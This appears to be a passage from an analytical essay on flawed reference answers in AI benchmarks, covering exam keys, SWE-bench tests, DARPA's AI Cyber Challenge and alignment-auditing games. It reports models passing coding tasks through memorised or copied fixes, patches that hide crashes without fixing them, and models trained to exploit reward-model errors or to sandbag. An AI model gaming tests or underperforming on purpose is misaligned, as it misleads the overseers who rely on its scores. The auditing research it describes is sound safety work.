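Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the repaired questions had flaws only in the worked explanation, which doesn't affect scoring, and the uncertain ones may be sound, so not all of the nearly three quarters that weren't accepted as released had wrong answers. On the revised exam, seven models scored about 8 to 12 points higher, but their order stayed the same.

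### Why a few wrong answers matter more near the top

Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions and a model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. If answers are free-form, two wrong answers will rarely match, so the model usually gets credit only where both it and the key are right.

| True accuracy | Official score | Share of rejected answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38.0% | 3% |
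| 80% | 76.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

When a model's accuracy is 40%, nearly every answer the key rejects is wrong. At 95%, about half of the rejected answers are correct, so someone studying the model's failures would spend about half the time on errors in the answer key.

As the agreement formula showed, a flawed key can reverse the order of two models when one of them repeats the key's mistakes, perhaps because the mistakes come from the same textbook. If 5% of the questions are wrongly keyed, a model with 98% accuracy that answers all of those correctly scores 93%. A model with 95% accuracy scores 94% if it gives the key's wrong answer on 2% of the questions and answers the other wrongly keyed ones correctly. If the models' true accuracies were 50% and 40%, those shared errors could not reverse the order.

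On Humanity's Last Exam, the seven models originally scored between 20% and 40%, far enough apart that the corrections did not change their overall order. But on the text-only questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, which moved it from third place to first.

Leading models now often score so high that errors in the answer key can decide a comparison between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems with fixed answers. If that key were wrong on 5% of the problems, Astra could reach 98% only by giving the key's wrong answer on at least three fifths of them. So either the key has very few errors left or the model gives the same wrong answer for most of them. Correcting the key on one or two problems could change which of two leading models is ahead.

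### An audit of six physics benchmarks

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before and after their check.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Flawed questions or keys | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 rejected, of 100 | 13 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
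| PRISM-Physics | 74 rejected, of 100 | 26 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 rejected, of 100 | 18 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 98 rejected, of 202 | 86 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70, whatever the model answered | 21 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On the first four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed 250 rejected answers and blamed the model for only 12. In 143 cases the question or its key was at fault. In the other 95, the key and the model were both right, but the grader failed to recognise that their answers matched. For example, PHYBench's scoring program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

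These grading failures affected some models more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol originally came last of three models on PHYBench, 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the audit, it came first by 0.3 points. That lead is too small to mean much on 87 questions, but the original 20-point deficit was clearly caused by the scoring.

GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 physics questions and matched the answer key at least once on 104 (51%). The physicists reviewed the other 98 and deleted 86, which raised the score to 104 out of 116 (90%). Deleting any 86 of those 98 questions would have raised the score by the same amount, so the increase doesn't show that the deletions were justified. That depends on the physicists' reasons for each one.

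The reviewers saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, so their verdicts were not fully independent of the model. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions. They agreed on the type of error in 140, and a third reviewer settled the other 56. The first two disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 of those 56. Even if the third reviewer had blamed the model in all 22, the total number of errors blamed on the model would have been at most 34 of 250.

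The other two audits are better evidence because the experts checked questions regardless of the model's answer. They also repaired most flawed questions instead of deleting them. One CritPt question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the results differ by a factor of four. The experts added the missing formula. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 questions and dropped one.

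CritPt's official key is secret, so the experts worked out their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers on the 56 questions with their original wording, compared with an official score of 32.3% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in evaluation. Nobody outside the benchmark can tell how much comes from wrong official answers and how much from the grader. The experts could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves, so their new key may share a few errors with the models.

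### Puzzles where better references lowered the scores

Correcting an answer key doesn't always raise scores. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *PUZZLING-BENCH* from 23,777 puzzles on the website Puzzling Stack Exchange, where the person who posts a puzzle normally knows the solution and marks the correct reply. For scoring, the researchers first used the opening hidden block of the accepted reply as a short reference answer. In about 10% of replies with several such blocks, the first block was a step in the reasoning rather than the solution. One reference answer was "B and A in a Bacon cipher", but the solution, TRON, came three blocks later.

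They then had a language model extract the final answer from each accepted reply without seeing any tested model's response. People reviewed 50 of the new references and found 46 correct. Of the other four, two contained extra text, which the researchers removed, and two were impossible to verify.

Replacing the old references with complete ones changed no model's score by more than 2.8 points on a test set of 255 puzzles, and the ranking stayed the same. The stronger models' scores fell slightly, GPT-6.1 Sol's from 76.0% to 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 68.9% to 66.1%. Some of the old references were fragments, and the LLM judge had accepted partial answers to puzzles with several parts, while the complete references required every part. The effect was small mainly because the judge was also given the full accepted reply, so it could usually identify the solution even when the short reference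 was wrong.

This experiment changed how the researchers extracted the answers but not which answers people had accepted, so it provides little evidence about errors in the accepted answers. It does show what can happen when evaluators replace references without first checking which responses failed. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer, but the benchmark doesn't yet credit the alternatives. This omission matters little when the best model scores 75%, but by the earlier arithmetic it would matter a great deal at 95%. The people who posted the puzzles often confirm alternative solutions in the comments, so the evaluators could add many of them to the key.

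### Proof checkers and computed answers

Some questions don't need an answer that an expert has worked out in advance. The alternatives differ in what they can cover.

| Method | Questions it can cover | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Mathematical statements that someone can write in a formal language | Whether the formal statement matches the intended question |
| Calculation from records | Counts, medians and comparisons within a database | Whether the records are correct and complete |
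| Consistency check | Questions whose answers must fit a known limit or another answer | Whether a consistent answer is true |
| LLM judgment of novelty | Proposed ideas that a model can compare with earlier papers | Whether an earlier paper exists that the search missed |

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. The evaluator supplies a statement, a person or model writes a proof, and a small program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Any valid proof passes, even if it resembles nothing in the literature, so an answer key doesn't limit which proofs can be marked correct.

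An answer key cannot contain the proof of a problem that is still open. Chandra and colleagues cite two formerly open problems that AI agents recently solved, both with formal proofs. One is the Navier–Stokes problem of whether solutions of the equations for fluid flow can break down. The other is a conjecture about percolation, the study of how random links join into large clusters, and its proof is in Lean.

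Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If a mistake in a definition makes it impossible to satisfy, any claim about the objects it defines is trivially true, and a short, worthless proof passes. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. A failed attempt to prove a statement also doesn't show whether it is false.

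Many scientific questions don't fit this format. A proof can show what follows from the equations for a fluid, but not that those equations describe a real flow. Proofs in ordinary language also need human readers. Chandra and colleagues compare their test with First Proof, a challenge in which people assess proofs for unpublished mathematical problems.

For questions about data, a program can calculate the answers. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) did this for 755 questions about solar cells, using 45,441 records of experimental devices. They had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 4,530 answers from six systems. Its verdicts were right 99.4% of the time with the computed key and 84.9% of the time without it. Without the key, it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones.

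Giving the judge the passages that the systems had retrieved raised its accuracy only to 86.1%. Eight passages aren't enough to check a median over hundreds of devices. The judge still estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, but only because its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly cancelled out.

### Consistency checks

Consistency checks look for answers that can't be true together or that break a known rule. One exam question in the physics audit asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative, yet the official answer was −√2. A reader could spot this error without solving the problem. However, the check can't confirm that the correct answer is 2 − √2, because every positive number passes it.

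Repeating a question is another simple check, because contradictory answers prove that at least one is wrong. But a model can also be consistently wrong. When Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade a random sample of 300 answers again without the key, it gave the same verdict 97.3% of the time, although only 84.9% of its verdicts on the full set were right. Most of its mistakes must therefore have been stable, and repetition would not have exposed them.

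### Asking a model whether an idea is new

A proposed research question has no answer key because nobody has answered it yet. One earlier paper is enough to show that a question isn't new, but no search can prove that such a paper doesn't exist. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested models on 40 questions from conference papers that appeared after the models' training. Peer reviewers had accepted the work as new, and Zyskind removed the papers from the models' search results.

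When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no to whether each of 40 unstudied questions had been studied, it correctly answered "no" for 98% of them. In its ordinary answers, it plainly said the question was unstudied for only 8%. The other answers mostly hedged, for example by describing related work as having done most of the research. All six leading systems had a similar gap, from 30 to 90 percentage points, and across 22 models the gap tended to grow with capability. Always answering "no" would have scored 100% on these questions, but the six systems were also 89% to 99% accurate on sets that mixed studied and unstudied questions.

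The models also exaggerated how closely earlier papers matched. On the 40 questions, they claimed 43 times that a paper nearly answered the question. Of those claims, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of the 34 when they checked the papers separately. Building the final answer from the yes-or-no verdict and these separate checks raised Astra's share of plain statements from 8% to 95%. Evaluators can therefore get more reliable results by asking whether a particular paper answers a particular question than by asking for a general opinion on novelty.

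LLM judges can also make the opposite mistake and overrate models' output. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by models with questions reconstructed from published papers. LLM judges rated the models' questions as more novel, while human experts preferred those from the papers and found many of the models' questions too narrow. The scoring favored the models because it compared the best of five generated questions with a single published one.

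An LLM judge's verdict can depend more on the wording of its instructions than on the ideas it compares. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) showed six LLM judges pairs of research ideas and asked which was more novel. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. The same change helped one judge and hurt another. When a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same pair, one of them must be wrong, even if the reviewers were also wrong about which idea was new. Giving the judges related papers or more time to reason helped little.

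## Software tests that reject correct fixes, and real bugs among planted ones

Evaluators can score coding agents by running their code instead of comparing it with a written answer, but someone still has to decide what to check. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified runs each agent's fix against tests that programmers wrote for an earlier human fix. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find security flaws, gave credit for any flaw a system could demonstrate, even one the organisers had not known about.

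### How a past fix becomes a test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report problems there as "issues", and programmers propose fixes as "pull requests". Each task is based on an issue that somebody has already fixed. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but doesn't see the fix or the tests.

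OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests used to judge whether an agent's change is correct. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the human fix, and are used to check that the agent's change hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

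Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests can depend on details that are not in the issue. One task is to fix a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes but ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. An agent that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

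Tests can also cover more than the task describes. A pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues with one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fix that issue correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

The reference pool here contains only the original fix, much like MS MARCO's one labelled passage per query. The tests were written with that fix in mind, and they accept some different fixes, but only if the differences don't affect the test results.

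### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then widely used to report progress. Over the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from faulty tasks.

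OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The task counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
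| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, because nobody audited the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. A model that passed everything except the 82 would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to that limit.

Like the chlamydia retests, the audit focused on results that had counted against a system, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong fixes.

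Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. To see how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

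A model that has memorized some of the original fixes can outscore one that writes correct fixes more often. Suppose the 82 flawed tasks reject every fix from a model that hasn't seen the original. Model A writes correct fixes for 90% of all tasks but has memorized none of the originals, so it passes 376 of the 418 other tasks and scores 75.2%. Model B writes correct fixes for only 84%, so it passes 351 of those 418, but it has memorized enough to pass 31 of the flawed tasks as well. Its total of 382 gives it a score of 76.4%.

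### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks take their tasks from past changes to real projects, but SWE-Bench Pro's are longer and more realistic. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

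An automated filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher then made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. A lower figure is expected because OpenAI's count also includes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

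The best score is suspiciously high for a benchmark with this many broken tasks. If a model passed every sound task, plus every task whose main flaw was lenient tests, it would score 76.7% by the agents' labels and 75.3% by the engineers'. The best model scored 80.3%, so it also passed some tasks with overly strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions. It may have guessed what the tests required or known the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

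### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

Estimates of how many passing fixes are wrong depend on how the fixes are checked. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined fixes from three coding tools. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the human programmer changed, so a fix can break another part of the project and still pass. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, an average of 7.8% of the passing fixes turned out to be wrong, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points. The 7.8% figure is a minimum, because a project's full set of tests can also miss errors.

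People who read the code find faulty fixes that the tests miss. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual analysis of 251 fixes by an agent based on GPT-4, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the passing fixes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, and many of their rejections were for code that did not work properly.

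METR's figure is not an estimate of how many fixes are wrong, because maintainers also reject working code if it is badly written, and the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted fixes partly cancel out, but less so for better agents. Suppose a benchmark's tests reject 10% of correct fixes and accept 30% of wrong ones. An agent that correctly fixes 400 of 500 tasks loses credit for 40 of them and gains credit for 30 of its 100 wrong fixes. It scores 78%, close to its true 80%. A stronger agent that correctly fixes 480 tasks loses credit for 48 and gains credit for only 6 of its 20 wrong fixes, so it scores 87.6% instead of 96%. A benchmark that was fairly accurate for early agents can underrate later ones.

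### A contest that accepted unlisted flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours, looking for vulnerabilities (security flaws) in real open-source software and trying to patch them. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in copies of the software, most of them modelled on past ones (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaws and were included only to test whether the systems would find real ones.

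The systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Those are 86% and 68% of the 63 planted flaws. DARPA first announced 77% and 61% because it believed there were 70, and its later correction of the total raised the systems' recall by nine points, although they had found no more flaws.

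The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, and every team found at least one. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, along with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, counts 27 candidates. The counts may differ partly because people judged differently whether two crashes had the same cause. On Zhang and colleagues' figures, 25 of the 79 distinct flaws found, or 32%, were unplanned, and scoring against the organisers' list alone would have counted them as errors.

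Real flaws earned the same points as planted ones. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) offered up to 2 points for proving a flaw and up to 6 for patching it, with the points falling to half by the deadline. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash when the organisers ran it. After the round, the organisers compiled the final list of flaws by combining the teams' proofs with their own and grouping those that had the same cause.

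In the guide's example, one team finds a flaw that neither the other teams nor the organisers found, and it goes on the list like any other. This removes the disadvantage that the leave-out-uniques test measures in search collections. FuzzingBrain, a finalist, found six unplanned flaws, including two that no other team found. If it had entered later and been scored against a fixed list of the other teams' finds, those two would have earned no credit.

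### What reproducing a crash establishes

Anyone can check a reproducible crash or a formal proof, even if they did not expect it. In SWE-bench, however, the tests that define a correct fix are set before the agent starts work. If they reject an unusual but valid fix, the agent has no other way to show that it is valid.

Reproducing a crash still involves choices, such as how many times to run an input. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input up to 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran the input for this flaw once, detected no crash and discarded a valid proof. The rules also counted a flaw only if it caused a crash through one of the test programs supplied with the software, so a serious flaw that never did so would have earned nothing.

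A flaw that causes a crash may be unimportant or already known. After the contest, the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates before anyone reported them to the projects. Woeste, who works for the fund that organised this checking, notes that some were not security problems by the projects' own standards. Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect any type of exception (a kind of error) when it processes a document, so its maintainers don't treat exceptions as vulnerabilities. Some projects had already fixed the flaws before Ada Logics reproduced them, and one flaw was already known to OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software automatically.

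Failing to reproduce a reported flaw is weak evidence that the report is false. During the final, the organisers sent out 13 bug reports, five of them false, and asked the systems to judge each one. Three teams' systems relied mainly on matching reports with crashes they had already produced. This method could confirm a report but couldn't reject one, and Team Atlanta's system also accepted two of the false reports. Two teams that had a language model judge every report got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

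For the same reason, nobody can calculate what share of the real flaws the systems found. The 86% applies only to planted flaws, which may have been easier to find than real ones. Fuzzing, a standard automated method that runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### Why patches are harder to verify than flaws

One crash proves that a flaw exists, but proving that a patch works requires showing that no input still triggers the flaw and that the program otherwise behaves as before. The contest's organisers approximated this by pooling the crashes that they and the teams had found. A patch had to stop every pooled crash for the same flaw, and the patched program had to pass its functional tests. The check is strict for flaws that many teams found but weak for a flaw that only one team found, because the patch may have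 to stop just one known crash.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many wrong patches such checks let through. They gave two AI agents, the general-purpose Claude Code and a simpler security agent, a proof of each of the 63 planted flaws. Two reviewers then read the patches that passed the automatic checks.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed | Flaws whose patches failed manual review |
|---|---|---|
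| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (37.7%) |
| Security agent | 57 | 26 (45.6%) |

Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways that the tests didn't cover. These rates are much higher than the 7.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but they aren't directly comparable because running more tests and reading the code are different checks. Both agents used a model from February 2025, so current models may do better.

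Generating the patches with language models cost about $341, far less than the two person-weeks of labor spent manually checking whether they were correct.

### False and duplicate reports

The contest's rules were meant to stop teams from flooding the organisers with guesses. For each challenge, they multiplied a team's points by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, one with 50% accuracy lost about 6% of its points, and one with 20% would have lost 41%. The table gives the results that Zhang and colleagues report for the whole final.

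| Team | Proofs of flaws | Accurate | Patches | Accurate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 100% | 37 | 83.8% | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 31 | 90.3% | 24 | 79.2% | 0.6 |
| Theori | 55 | 61.8% | 63 | 31.7% | 16.3 |
| FuzzingBrain | 35 | 80.0% | 60 | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 31 | 90.3% | 11 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 45 | 91.1% | 4 | 75.0% | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 100% | 3 | 33.3% | 1.1 |

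Across all teams, about 84% of the proofs but only 49% of the patches were accurate. The patch figure is lower partly because a working patch counted as inaccurate if the team's other patches made it unnecessary. Theori finished third but would have finished second without the penalty.

Duplicate proofs carried no penalty. The organisers could check them automatically, and different ways of triggering the same flaw helped them test patches. But Lacrosse's system produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Removing duplicates too aggressively can also make a system miss flaws. Five of the planted flaws were in the same function and differed only by line number, and some systems treated them as one.

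Outside a contest, software maintainers, often volunteers, must sort real reports from false and repeated ones. Woeste describes low-quality reports as a plague on open-source projects, which is why Ada Logics checked every candidate before reporting it. FuzzingBrain has since reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Its self-reported false positive rate is below 5%. If that is right, at most three of the 19 unconfirmed reports are false, and most of the others are real flaws.

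## Audits of models with planted hidden behaviours

AI companies audit their language models for behaviour they did not intend, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. If an auditor finds nothing, the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed something, and nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours to check against. Researchers therefore train a behaviour into a model and test whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted security flaws for the same reason.

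Planting hidden behaviours in a model lets evaluators measure an auditor's recall. Marks (2025) points out in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that with an ordinary model, evaluators can check whether the behaviours an auditor reports are real, but not how many it missed. However, evaluators only know which behaviours they planted. The model also has habits from its earlier training, and the planting can have side effects. An auditor that reports one of these habits or side effects is right about the model, but its answer isn't in the reference pool.

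### Four human teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the auditing game that later work builds on. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings of the chatbot's answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They taught a version of Claude that reward models make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, so the researchers were confident that it had a general goal of getting high reward-model scores.

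Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. After they had investigated freely, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and for any other bad behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 biases. Three teams succeeded, after finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams, and warns that a real model's training data may not contain such a clear explanation.

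According to Marks, the model also had oddities unrelated to its hidden goal. A team that correctly reported one of these would have received no credit for it under the grading scheme.

Auditing games with human players also produce very little data. A team can't replay a game once it knows the answer, and teams differ in skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game about models that deliberately do badly on tests. The game had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate.

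### Agents that can repeat the game

In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human teams with auditing agents. Every copy of an agent starts without knowing the answer, so researchers can run the same game many times and report a success rate.

One agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity solved the reward-model game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

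If the attempts were independent and the combining step always recognised a correct finding, four agents would succeed 43% of the time and ten would succeed 75%. A rate of 42% from many agents therefore suggests that the copies often made the same mistakes, or that the combining step missed some correct findings. Search pools built from similar systems have the same weakness.

A different agent, which holds hundreds of test conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. This result isn't comparable with the 42%, because a person has to review the many suspicious transcripts the agent produces.

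The researchers also used the reward-model game both to develop and to test the agent. Anthropic took steps to limit the effect of this overlap but accepts that the agent's scores on this game may be unrepresentative.

### The AuditBench test

One auditing game can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four models trained in different ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, appear only in particular situations. The models rarely admit to the behaviour when asked.

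An attempt has four steps:

1. An agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that researchers have planted a behaviour in the model, but not which one.
2. The agent investigates by chatting with the model, in most configurations with one extra tool, until it has written 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text).
3. It cuts its list of suspected behaviours to ten at most.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the guesses alongside a description of the planted behaviour. The attempt succeeds if any guess captures that behaviour.

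The researchers made 16 attempts per model with each of 13 configurations, or 896 attempts per configuration. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Batches of unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies with the opening words already chosen | 51.6% |
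| None (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

With the best tool, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 openings, such as the first line of a memo, and the audited model continues them as plain text. The continuations can reveal subjects from the audited model's training. The tool helped mainly on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it, where the agent succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. It helped only modestly on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations, so its overall lead depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

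### How the choice of behaviours affects the ranking

Petri is an automated auditor that plays out test scenarios with a model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it about 318 times on each model and gave the agent summaries of the 50 conversations that looked most concerning or bizarre. With these summaries, the agent did slightly worse overall than with chat alone, but the result varied greatly between behaviours. The totals for all 14 behaviours in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

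| Planted behaviour | Default agent | With Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| All 14 behaviours | 318 of 896 | 277 of 896 |

Changing one of the 14 planted behaviours could reverse the order of the default and Petri agents. If the researchers had replaced the animal behaviour with one on which each agent did as well as it did on agreeing with users, the default agent's total would have fallen to 275 and the Petri agent's would have risen to 281.

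Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model chances to commit serious sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. The 30.9% is therefore good evidence that those scenarios don't suit this list of behaviours, but only weak evidence of how useful Petri would be in an audit where the problem could be anything.

### What the scoring rule rewards

An AuditBench attempt scores 1 if any of its ten guesses matches the planted behaviour and 0 otherwise, regardless of the order of the guesses. This is equivalent to recall in the first ten search results for a topic with one known relevant document.

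An agent that reports a real behaviour nobody planted gets no credit and uses up one of its ten guesses, just as if it had invented the behaviour. This doesn't hurt the agent's score if it has ten suspicions or fewer. But an agent with good evidence for 15 behaviours has to leave out five, and if it can't tell which one the researchers planted, it has a one in three chance of leaving that one out. An agent that found only the planted behaviour would be able to report it without having to choose.

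The agent's instructions add to this problem. They define the target as "a reproducible pattern that would matter in deployment", which can easily describe a behaviour that nobody planted. But at the end, the agent must keep the behaviours that researchers are most likely to have inserted on purpose. It can therefore do better by predicting what researchers would plant, which doesn't help in auditing an ordinary model.

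The rule also has no penalty for false reports, and the instructions encourage the agent to submit close to ten guesses. If there were 50 equally plausible behaviours, an agent that never spoke to the model could name ten of them and succeed 20% of the time. The real chance rate is probably lower, because the judge rejects vague answers. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), which uses the same agent and scorer to look for planted preferences, a report has to name the preference, such as one for owls, and "the model seems biased" counts as a failure. Evaluators could estimate the chance rate by comparing the guesses about one model with the behaviour planted in another.

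In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on and 53% of the time with the next best tool they compared. But models with the add-on often report behaviours they don't have. They described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models with that behaviour and in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models without it. The agent can include such false reports among its ten guesses without penalty, while a company would have to investigate each one.

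The same findings can also pass under one rule and fail under another. Shenoy and colleagues asked a copy of the model from the reward-model game 100 questions. With the add-on, its answers described 16 of its 52 behaviours but never the goal behind them. The original game would count this as a failure, because the goal and most of the behaviours are missing. Scored by recall, the result would be 31%. If any one of the 52 behaviours were enough, as under AuditBench's rule, it would be a complete success.

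### Two auditors in the opposite order

A precision score would penalise invented behaviours, but it would also count as errors any real behaviours that nobody planted. Suppose two auditors each examine ten models, each with one planted behaviour, and submit ten guesses per model for people to check.

Auditor A finds 6 of the 10 planted behaviours and Auditor B finds 4. Reviewers then try to reproduce all the remaining guesses. They confirm 4 of A's and 16 of B's, and B's 16 include all 4 of A's, so the reference grows from 10 behaviours to 26.

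| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench's rule | 6/10 = 60% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Precision, planted behaviours only | 6/100 = 6% | 4/100 = 4% |
| Precision after checking | 10/100 = 10% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Recall after checking | 10/26 = 38% | 20/26 = 77% |

A leads on both original scores, but B leads on both after checking. If they make the same number of guesses, B overtakes A once it has found three more confirmed unplanted behaviours than A.

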